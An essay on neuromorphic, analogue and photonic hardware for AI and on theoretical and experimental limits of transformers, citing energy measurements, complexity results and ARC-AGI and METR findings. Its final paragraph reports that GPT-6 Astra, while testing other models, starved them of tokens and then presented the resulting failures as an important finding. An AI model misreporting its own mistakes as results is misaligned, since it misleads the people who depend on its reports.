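IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that works this way, was up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 on image recognition. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced each token in under a millisecond. By IBM's measurements, the GPU closest to it in speed used about 73 times as much energy. That test favoured NorthPole, because GPUs are least efficient when they have to respond quickly. In 2025 IBM filled a rack with 288 cards and ran three copies of a model with 8 billion weights.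 A single Nvidia B200 GPU has enough memory for 45 copies of that model at four bits per weight, though it could not serve them all as quickly.

Memory makers have instead approached the problem by adding arithmetic circuits to memory chips. Samsung's version can read data inside the chip four times as fast as it can send data out. An SK Hynix prototype running a model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 330 tokens a second for one user. An H100 could read that model's 16-bit weights at most 250 times a second, so the prototype's advantage is small. The added circuits also take up room that could have held data.

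### Sparse signals

When a neuron stays silent, the neurons downstream have nothing to respond to. The equivalent in an artificial network is a value of zero. Hardware can skip every multiplication by zero and avoid fetching the weights involved. If 80% of the values are zero, an ideal chip does a fifth of the work.

GPUs gain little from zeros scattered at random, because their threads carry out the same instruction in lockstep and their memory delivers neighbouring values in blocks. Intel's Loihi 2 chip has 120 small cores, each with its own memory, which send messages only for nonzero values. Hala Point, the largest Loihi 2 system, links 1,152 of these chips.

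Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, give the most informative measurements for a language model. They used a model with 370 million weights that replaces attention with a simpler running memory and restricts nearly all its weights to three values, so the chip can add instead of multiply. They put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip and compared the system with two transformers, one with 400 million weights and one with 500 million, running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. All three models served one request at a time.

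| Generating text | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 |
| Transformers on the Jetson | 12.6–15.4 | 719–1,200 |
| Same 370-million model on an H100 | 13.2–13.5 | 9,800–10,100 |

Loihi 2 therefore used between a third and just over half of the Jetson's energy. But the 370-million-parameter model was less accurate, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, while the 500-million-parameter transformer averaged 51.1%. The Loihi 2 figures also leave out the layers that convert between tokens and numbers, which would take about seven more chips. The 24 chips drew about 17 watts, nearly as much as a brain, but the model they ran had less than a hundred-thousandth as many weights as a brain has synapses.

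The comparison with the H100 is much less reliable. That chip can read 370 million 16-bit weights from its memory about 4,500 times a second, but it ran at only 13 tokens a second, so something other than memory speed, probably the software, was limiting it. When the same H100 processed a 16,000-token prompt in parallel, it used only 0.9 millijoules per token, against 3.7 for Loihi 2.

From tests on one chip, Abreu and colleagues had predicted that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per generated token. The measured figure was seven times higher, partly because of communication between chips. The researchers expect to lower it with further work.

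In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to set small values to zero. This removed 76% of its multiplications and lowered its average test score from 41.9% to 39.7%. They project that Loihi 2 would then use 75 millijoules per token, a 5.4-fold saving, but they did not run the sparse model on the chip. They assume that time and energy fall in proportion to the work skipped. The paper's headline projections, 37 times the speed of a transformer on the Jetson and a sixteenth of the energy, are for reading a 500-token prompt. For generating text, the projections are about 17 times the speed and a tenth of the energy.

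Hardware often saves less energy than the number of skipped operations suggests. In *SymbolicLight V2*, Liu (2026) measured a partly event-driven model with 194 million weights on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire for each design. Energy use per complete request fell by 24% to 28%. The FPGA card would have used about 83% of its energy even while loaded but idle, so most of the saving came from finishing sooner. Liu also estimates that the card used 89% less energy than an Nvidia RTX 5090 to generate text, but the GPU was running 32-bit arithmetic and was not in its most efficient configuration.

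Other language models use spikes in their design but have run only on GPUs. SpikeGPT reached 216 million weights, and the largest is SpikingBrain (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with versions of 7 and 76 billion weights. Its developers calculated that its spike-based operations would use 97.7% less energy than 16-bit multiplications on suitable hardware, and 85% less than 8-bit ones. These figures leave out memory, which usually uses far more energy than arithmetic. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes memory transfers, but its energy figures are also estimates rather than measurements.

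In 2023, researchers ran a small recurrent network on SpiNNaker 2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester that links 152 ordinary processor cores. The network was the first language model to run on a neuromorphic chip, and it matched LSTMs, the standard networks before transformers.

#### Working without a clock

Neurons also fire without a central clock. Most chips have one, a regular pulse that keeps their circuits in step, and *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* reports that it uses 20% to 45% of a chip's power. *SENECA*, which describes a neuromorphic processor, says most designers still keep the clock because it makes a circuit's behaviour independent of the exact timing of its transistors.

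In June 2026 Hava Siegelmann's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst proposed Asynchronous Neural Turing networks, or ANT, which have no common clock and update only the neurons needed at each step. Unlike many spiking designs, they can learn through standard gradient methods. Antipov (2026), in *20 ватт против миллионов*, cites an estimate that the approach could cut energy use by orders of magnitude, but reports no measurement on a chip. If a clock takes 45% of the power, removing it can cut energy use by at most a factor of 1.8, so nearly all of the estimated saving would have to come from leaving neurons idle.

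### Low voltage and slow speed

The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Halving a chip's voltage from 0.7 to 0.35 volts would cut that energy to a quarter, but the transistors would switch much more slowly and make more errors. The brain can function with slow neurons because billions of them work at once.

Sensors also don't need to be fast. The Speck chip, which combines a camera with a spiking processor, needs only 0.7 to 15 milliwatts for typical vision tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026). Its pixels respond only when the scene changes, like those of other event cameras. Riaz reports that such cameras already track debris in space, and that the Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for low-power cameras and sensors. Neuromorphic hardware has made the most commercial progress in this area.

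Spiking chips save energy mainly by performing fewer operations, not by using unusually little energy for each one. Richter and colleagues cite two spiking chips that use 0.53 and 3.3 picojoules per synaptic operation. An H100 at full speed uses about 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, and a synaptic operation in the brain uses about 0.01 picojoules by Lennie's figures. At least one of the spiking chips was made with a much older manufacturing process than the H100, and would use less energy per operation if made with a newer one.

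Running slowly makes less sense in a data centre, where chips cost more than electricity. For the example AGI that draws 20 kilowatts, the chips cost $6.50 an hour and the power $1.60. Using twice as many chips at half the speed and half the total power would save 80 cents an hour on electricity but add $6.50 an hour for chips. Operators can still make small adjustments. *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning* (Vahdatpour and Zhang, 2026) reports that lowering the voltage and clock rate of ordinary hardware can cut the energy for running language models by up to 30%.

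### Analogue signals

An analogue circuit can multiply with one or a few transistors, while a digital multiplier needs hundreds. The analogue circuit needs so few because the current through a device depends on both the input and the value the device stores. Currents also add up where wires meet, as in Mead's circuits, so an array of these devices can multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step.

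Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, apply this to attention. A transformer compares each new token with stored lists of numbers, called keys, for the earlier tokens, and uses the results to mix a second set of lists, called values. These lists make up the KV cache, which a GPU has to fetch from memory for every token. In the analogue design, keys and values stay in place as electric charge:

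1. The new token's query arrives as pulses of different lengths.
2. Each cell lets through a current that depends on its charge, for as long as the pulse lasts.
3. The currents add up on shared wires, which gives a score for each earlier token.
4. A circuit turns the scores into new pulses and sends them through a second array, which holds the values.
5. A digital counter reads the result.

In simulations, the design used up to 100,000 times less energy for attention than a GPU. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), which one of the design's inventors co-wrote, puts the saving at about 10,000 times. Both figures apply only to attention. If attention took half of a model's energy, eliminating that half would only halve the total.

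The design gives up a good deal of precision by storing keys and values in three bits and reading results in five. It also replaces softmax, the function that normally turns scores into proportions, with one that is easier to build. The design was tested with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using perplexity, a measure of uncertainty in which lower is better. Before adjustment, the circuit's distortions resulted in a perplexity of 1,757. Rescaling the signals reduced it to 21, and further training made the model about as accurate as the original.

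The stored charge also leaks away, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds in ordinary silicon. The design attends to the last 1,024 tokens, so the model would have to produce about 200,000 tokens a second to use them all before their charge faded. Transistors made from other materials can hold charge for seconds, which would let the model run at normal speeds.

Converting between analogue and digital signals also uses energy, which can cancel the saving. Leroux and colleagues avoid most conversions by passing pulses directly from one array to the next. This is harder across a whole model, because noise builds up from layer to layer. More precision also takes more energy, about four times as much for each extra bit by Cannell's calculation for synapses.

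Ulmann and colleagues also describe a mathematical result that bears on whether AGI needs analogue hardware. In theory, an analogue machine that handled infinitely precise numbers could solve problems that no digital computer can. But if the machine has to tolerate small errors, as any real one must, it can compute exactly what a digital computer can. A similar equivalence holds for efficiency, if one measures analogue effort by the length of the path the system traces rather than by the time it takes. So analogue hardware could make intelligence more efficient, but it couldn't compute anything that digital chips can't.

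### Light, heat and living cells

Photonic chips multiply by sending light through devices that alter its strength or phase. One recognised spoken vowels in 2017. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described a processor that ran image networks and a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. The multiplication takes very little energy, but converting between light and electricity takes a lot. Photonic processors must also fetch their weights from electronic memory, because no practical optical memory exists. Most companies in the field now concentrate on optical links between chips, where light has a clearer advantage.

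Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise to draw samples from a probability distribution. Normal Computing has built a circuit board with eight coupled cells that draws samples and inverts small matrices. In 2025, another company, Extropic, used simulations to calculate that its design could generate small images with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses.

Living neurons have achieved even less. In 2022, researchers led by the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified game of Pong, and the cells got better at returning the ball. Neither living neurons nor thermodynamic computers have run a large language model.

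| Approach | Largest language model run | Energy result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 8 billion weights | About 1/73 of the closest GPU in speed, for a 3-billion model | Measured |
| Arithmetic in memory chips (SK Hynix) | 6.7 billion | Speed only | Measured |
| Loihi 2 | 370 million | 1/3 to just over 1/2 of a small Nvidia computer | Measured |
| Spiking model on GPUs (SpikingBrain) | 76 billion | 97.7% less for arithmetic | Calculated |
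| Analogue attention | GPT-2 | Up to 10,000 or 100,000 times less, for attention only | Simulated |
| Photonic processor | A version of BERT | Fewer operations per joule than an H100 | Measured |

Richter and colleagues call the Loihi 2 model the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware, but the measurements they use come from the 370-million-parameter version.

### Why GPUs still dominate

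GPUs account for roughly 80% of the money spent on AI accelerators. One reason is that spiking networks are hard to train. Backpropagation relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the error, but a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so a small change often has no effect. Researchers get around this by substituting a smooth curve for the spike during training, or by training an ordinary network and then converting it. A converted network is slow because it usually needs many time steps to reproduce the original values. The language models that have run on Loihi 2 and NorthPole were first trained on GPUs.

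Software is another obstacle. A programmer can try a new idea on a GPU in an afternoon with standard tools. To run their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for the chip's neurons, replace a common function with a lookup table, and add special neurons to sum the squares of a layer's values. They also had to choose the numerical precision carefully, because cutting signals from 16 bits to 8 would have lowered the average score by about a tenth. Their final settings lost no accuracy.

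Because of its scale, Nvidia can also spread the cost of designing a chip over millions of sales, while a company with a new design has to justify the same expense with few customers. Even a large company can fail at this. Tesla wound down its Dojo training computer in 2025, and Elon Musk called the second generation an "evolutionary dead end".

New hardware also has to beat the GPUs that will be on sale when it is ready. Ordinary AI chips usually become 40% more efficient each year, so their efficiency doubles in about two years. The twofold saving measured on Loihi 2 equals about two years of normal progress, and bringing a new kind of chip to market often takes longer. A lasting tenfold advantage would equal nearly seven years of progress and could justify rewriting the software.

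### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not become popular until the 2010s, when people began to train them on GPUs, chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group matched it with two processor cores and four GPUs.

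Olin-Ammentorp argues that language models won the hardware lottery because their training splits easily into parallel work. Advocates of brain-inspired hardware conclude that the success of GPUs is weak evidence that GPUs are the best route. Researchers tried thousands of ideas on GPUs and kept the ones that ran well there, so an equally promising spiking network might never have been tested fairly. Zador and colleagues similarly criticize the concentration of investment in transformers and GPUs as a narrow bet.

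This is a good reason to fund alternatives, but it doesn't show that any of them would outperform GPUs. The same argument could be used to defend any failed design, even a bad one. The advocates' case would be much stronger if a brain-inspired system beat a well-tuned GPU at the same task, with equal accuracy, in conditions that suit the new hardware. The Loihi 2 experiment came close to such a test, with one user, low power and a model chosen to suit the chip. It saved energy, but the model was less accurate. NorthPole did better, though it is a digital chip without spikes, and what it took from the brain was mainly the idea of keeping memory close to the computing.

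### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a more radical break with ordinary computers in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Digital computers separate software from hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any machine. This requires transistors that behave reliably and enough power to prevent errors. Hinton suggested giving up the separation. Each device could then be cheap, analogue and slightly different from every other, and learn to use its own quirks. He thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

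Such a device could not easily learn by backpropagation, which requires an exact description of how each part behaves. Hinton's paper proposes a method that works without this description. It runs the network once on real data and once on false data, and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. Hinton tested the method on small image tasks, and it has not been used to train a leading language model.

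Hinton called this "mortal computation" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. The weights of one device would be useless in another, much as one person's synapses would be in someone else's brain. A new device could learn by imitating the answers of an old one, but that takes time and loses detail. Thousands of identical digital models can each learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, which mortal devices could not do. Hinton has since argued that this ability may make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence.

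Being able to copy a trained model also saves energy. If each mortal device used as little energy to learn as a brain does, 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, training a million of them would take 3,500 gigawatt-hours. That is 70 times the estimated energy for training GPT-4, which can then run on any number of machines. Mortal hardware would therefore make most sense where a device works for many years on very little power and needs to learn things specific to its own body or surroundings, as a robot might.

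## Are there tasks that transformers cannot do at any size?

Better chips would make a transformer cheaper to run, but they would not help if its architecture ruled out something that general intelligence needs. Theorists have found such a limit for transformers that must answer in a single pass. In theory, the limit disappears once the model can write down intermediate steps and read them back, as leading models now do. Researchers have also reported barriers in experiments with multiplication, puzzles and unfamiliar rules. Later systems got past most of these, usually by reasoning for longer, running code or keeping better notes.

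### The limit on a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run in sequence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96, so every token it produces gets 96 rounds of attention, whether the question is easy or hard. Widening the layers lets the network do more in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied which tasks transformers cannot do by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

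The proof replaces each part of the transformer with such a circuit. Attention multiplies numbers, adds them up across all positions and divides, and threshold circuits of constant depth can do all of that. A circuit of constant depth can therefore compute one layer, or any fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits used to store each number in the network grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens that means some small multiple of 20 bits, while real networks mostly use 16 or fewer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

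A transformer therefore cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass once the input is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples are solving systems of linear equations, planning, and deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This assumes that these problems lie outside TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven. Some of them are also poor tests of human-level ability, because people and ordinary computers fail at large planning problems too.

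### An example with five cups

Put five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and swap them two at a time:

1. Start: A B C D E
2. Swap places 1 and 2: B A C D E
3. Swap places 2 and 5: B E C D A
4. Swap places 1 and 3: C E B D A
5. Swap places 2 and 3: C B E D A
6. Swap places 1 and 5: A B E D C

A person follows this by updating the row after each swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand steps. Some similar problems have a shortcut. If someone flips a light switch a thousand times, only the number of flips matters, and threshold gates can count them all at once. With cups, the order of the swaps matters too. Mathematicians know constant-depth shortcuts for up to four cups but none for five, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that most experts expect none to exist.

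A transformer could still use a faster method than following one swap at a time. One layer could combine every pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, all at once. The next layer could combine pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can use this kind of method if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Even if each round took three layers, 96 layers would allow 32 rounds, enough for about four billion swaps.

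The theorem is a weaker objection to large transformers than it first appears because, although any fixed network must fail at some input length, a deep enough network can succeed at any given length. The theorem does not show whether training would ever find the method, which is a harder question.

Slow neurons put a similar limit on what the brain can do in a fraction of a second. People who follow a thousand swaps do it by taking more time.

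### What chain of thought adds

A language model can also spend longer on a problem by writing a chain of thought. In the cup problem, it writes out the row after each swap. Each new row depends only on the last row and the next swap, so the calculation is small enough to fit into a few passes. A thousand swaps take about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a row. If each token uses a joule, the model uses as much energy as a brain does in eight minutes.

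Merrill and Sabharwal's limit does not cover a model that rereads its own output, as they point out themselves. Several later papers worked out how much each amount of intermediate text adds:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, a class close to TC⁰ |
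| Proportional to n | Cup-swapping and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| A fixed power of n | Anything an ordinary computer can solve in an amount of time that is a fixed power of n |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute at all |

The second and third rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which concludes that many step-by-step problems probably need a number of tokens proportional to the input's length, so a few words of working would not be enough for long problems. The last row appears in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes the machine's current state and memory contents as tokens, and carries out each step by writing a new stretch of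 text. Some proofs of these results use a simplified form of attention in which each position looks only at its best matches.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* also warns that these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The upper limits are more informative because a model cannot learn to do something that no choice of weights allows.

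Writing tokens is also a slow way to add steps, because each pass adds only one. A transformer can instead run the same layers repeatedly before producing any text, updating every position on each round. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results in which such looped transformers match chain of thought on any deterministic computation in the same number of rounds, and can solve strictly more problems when the number of rounds is logarithmic in the input length. In the cup problem, a looped network could combine all the pairs at once on each round and finish a thousand swaps in about ten rounds.

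### Running out of room

The last row of the table requires unlimited space, but real models have a context window, which limits how much text they can read at once. A network with a fixed window and fixed precision can be in only a finite number of states, so it cannot run some programs to the end. The same limit applies to a brain and to a laptop with no external storage.

External storage solves the problem for transformers, as it does for laptops. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Dale Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, to a simple program that stored and retrieved text. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to its weights, the model carried out every instruction of a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough memory. This method is far slower than a pocket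 calculator, but it shows that a transformer with external storage can, in principle, compute anything that any other computer can.

A transformer that can write, reread and store text can therefore, in principle, do any task that a computer can do. The theory doesn't rule out that it might need too many steps, make too many errors along the way, or fail to learn the right procedure. The experiments that seemed to reveal fundamental barriers show these problems instead.

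### Multiplication and the build-up of errors

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can combine simple steps into long calculations, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when it multiplied two three-digit numbers, 4% with four digits and never with five. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when trained to write out its working.

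"Faith and Fate" (2023) concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the general procedure. It also argued that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never.

Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so the theorem never ruled it out, even in one pass. Models had failed to learn it, and a different way of training fixed much of the problem. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained GPT-2 Small to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time during further training. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, whereas ordinary training could not get it past four digits. This is some of the clearest evidence about transformers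 on their own, because the model had no tools and was a small fraction of GPT-4's size. It does not settle whether the model would generalise to much longer numbers.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers made a similar argument about models trained to reason at length (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave such models four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

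Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds solved none of the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, failed at the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzle had about ten discs. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, although they had tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm made little difference.

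The best-known reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credited a different Anthropic model, Claude Opus, as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because a boat that holds three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules. The test still marked models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked the models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they wrote correct ones.

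The point about impossible puzzles is right, but the output limit explains only part of the collapse. At ten tokens a move, a ten-disc solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is also a different skill from carrying out the moves, and that program is a standard textbook exercise. Apple's team had found a real weakness in how reliably those models executed long procedures.

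In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed that this weakness was not permanent. They had a small OpenAI model solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the current position and the rules for choosing a move, and the model returned only the next move. Ordinary software repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

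Suppose a single call is wrong once in 500 times and its errors are independent. The chance that a wrong move is the first to get three votes ahead is then roughly (1/500)³, or one in 125 million, and the chance of any error in a million moves is below 1%. Errors therefore need not compound if something catches them along the way. But the transformer relied on people to divide the task into steps and supply the procedure, and on software to count the votes.

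### The ARC-AGI tests

The software engineer François Chollet designed a test that avoids long calculations and known procedures. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can make a system skilled at a familiar task by using enough data, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5%.

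For several years this looked like strong evidence against simply making language models larger. Then OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet's foundation made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, after checking that each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two ordinary people. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

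Competitors had to run their systems offline on modest hardware, so these results are unusually informative about efficiency. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a compressed version of an open Chinese language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 176 billion weights. Several agents write and test programs to transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The whole test ran for up to twelve hours on four of Nvidia's L4 chips. At their rated 72 watts each, the chips would use at most 3.5 kilowatt-hours, about what a brain uses in a week.

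A much smaller experiment isolates the transformer better. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on. After an hour and a half on one gaming GPU, it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, far more than GPT-4o did despite its vast training data. A plain transformer can therefore learn new rules from a few examples if its weights can change during the test. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the winning systems do much better with the help of large language models, code and search.

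#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of simple games with no rules or goals stated. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The test setup affected the first results, which seemed to show another barrier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings roughly tripled the score. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old text instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company so that the comparison is fair.

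It has since published scores for both arrangements. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, software from the model's developer preserves its internal reasoning. The first row below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal:

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
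| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

Each model has the same weights in both columns, so the gap of 30 to 48 points comes entirely from how much of its own work it retained. The theory predicts this, since a transformer that loses its intermediate steps also loses most of their benefit. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about an architecture until someone has tested the same network with a better memory.

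With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That comes close to Chollet's criterion, although it counts only actions in the game, not the enormous amount of text the model had already learned from. Chollet's foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

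### Marcus and the edge of the training data

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on problems outside the range of their training examples. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a small network to copy binary numbers. All the examples were even, so they all ended in 0. When he gave the network an odd number, its answer still ended in 0, although a person would see at once that the rule is to copy.

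The network's design caused the failure. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the last input had always been 0, so the weights on that input never changed. Each digit had its own weights, so nothing the network learned about the other digits could carry over to the last one. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables and explicit rules, such as "output = input, whatever the input is", and he has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

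Transformers avoid that failure because they use the same weights at every position and attention can copy a token from one place to another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found parts of trained transformers that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They do this even in random sequences that the model could not have memorised, so the network has in effect learned a rule with a variable in it.

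Marcus's broader claim is harder to test because a leading model's training data covers so much that outsiders can seldom tell what lies beyond it. GPT-4's failure at five-digit multiplication supported Marcus, and he presented Apple's paper as possibly a "knockout blow". The strongest evidence against the claim is new mathematics, since the proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades. Faisal describes two further results from 2026: OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude.

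These proofs refute the strong version of Marcus's argument, that such systems can only recombine answers they have seen. A weaker version survives, because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely and new proofs usually combine known methods. The results therefore leave open how well AI copes when nobody has defined the problem, which ARC Prize plans to test.

The way the successful systems work also partly supports Marcus. In July 2025 he argued that models which write and run code had "accidentally vindicated" his hybrids, and many of the best ARC-AGI entries are models of this kind. Tufa Labs, the team that won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, had earlier that year entered a small language model that ARC Prize describes as playing the games by writing and running Python. But the code runs on ordinary processors, which have existed for decades. If a transformer needs a Python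 interpreter to be reliable, we can give it one, so that need is weak evidence that AGI requires a new kind of network or chip.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour makes the two approaches even harder to distinguish. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus expected that engineers would have to build in symbols of this kind, but the model wrote them itself in its working notes.

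### What the results of 2026 leave open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the full architecture of its leading models, which supply some of this evidence. These models are probably based on the transformer but may contain other components. Their successes are therefore strong evidence that today's chips can support these abilities, and weaker evidence that an unmodified transformer can. Anyone can inspect open models such as the one in Frieder's entry, though that model also departs from the original transformer by using only some of its weights and attending to only some of the earlier text.

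The evaluation group METR measures the "time horizon" of AI agents. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has not levelled off, as it should have if compounding errors set a fixed limit on transformers.

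A 50% success rate is a low standard, however. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) has suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate throughout a task. If so, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

METR also found that models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to the article, is that reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but is hard to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. A different architecture trained in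 the same way could easily have the same weakness.

Epoch AI found the same unevenness when it tried to automate its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

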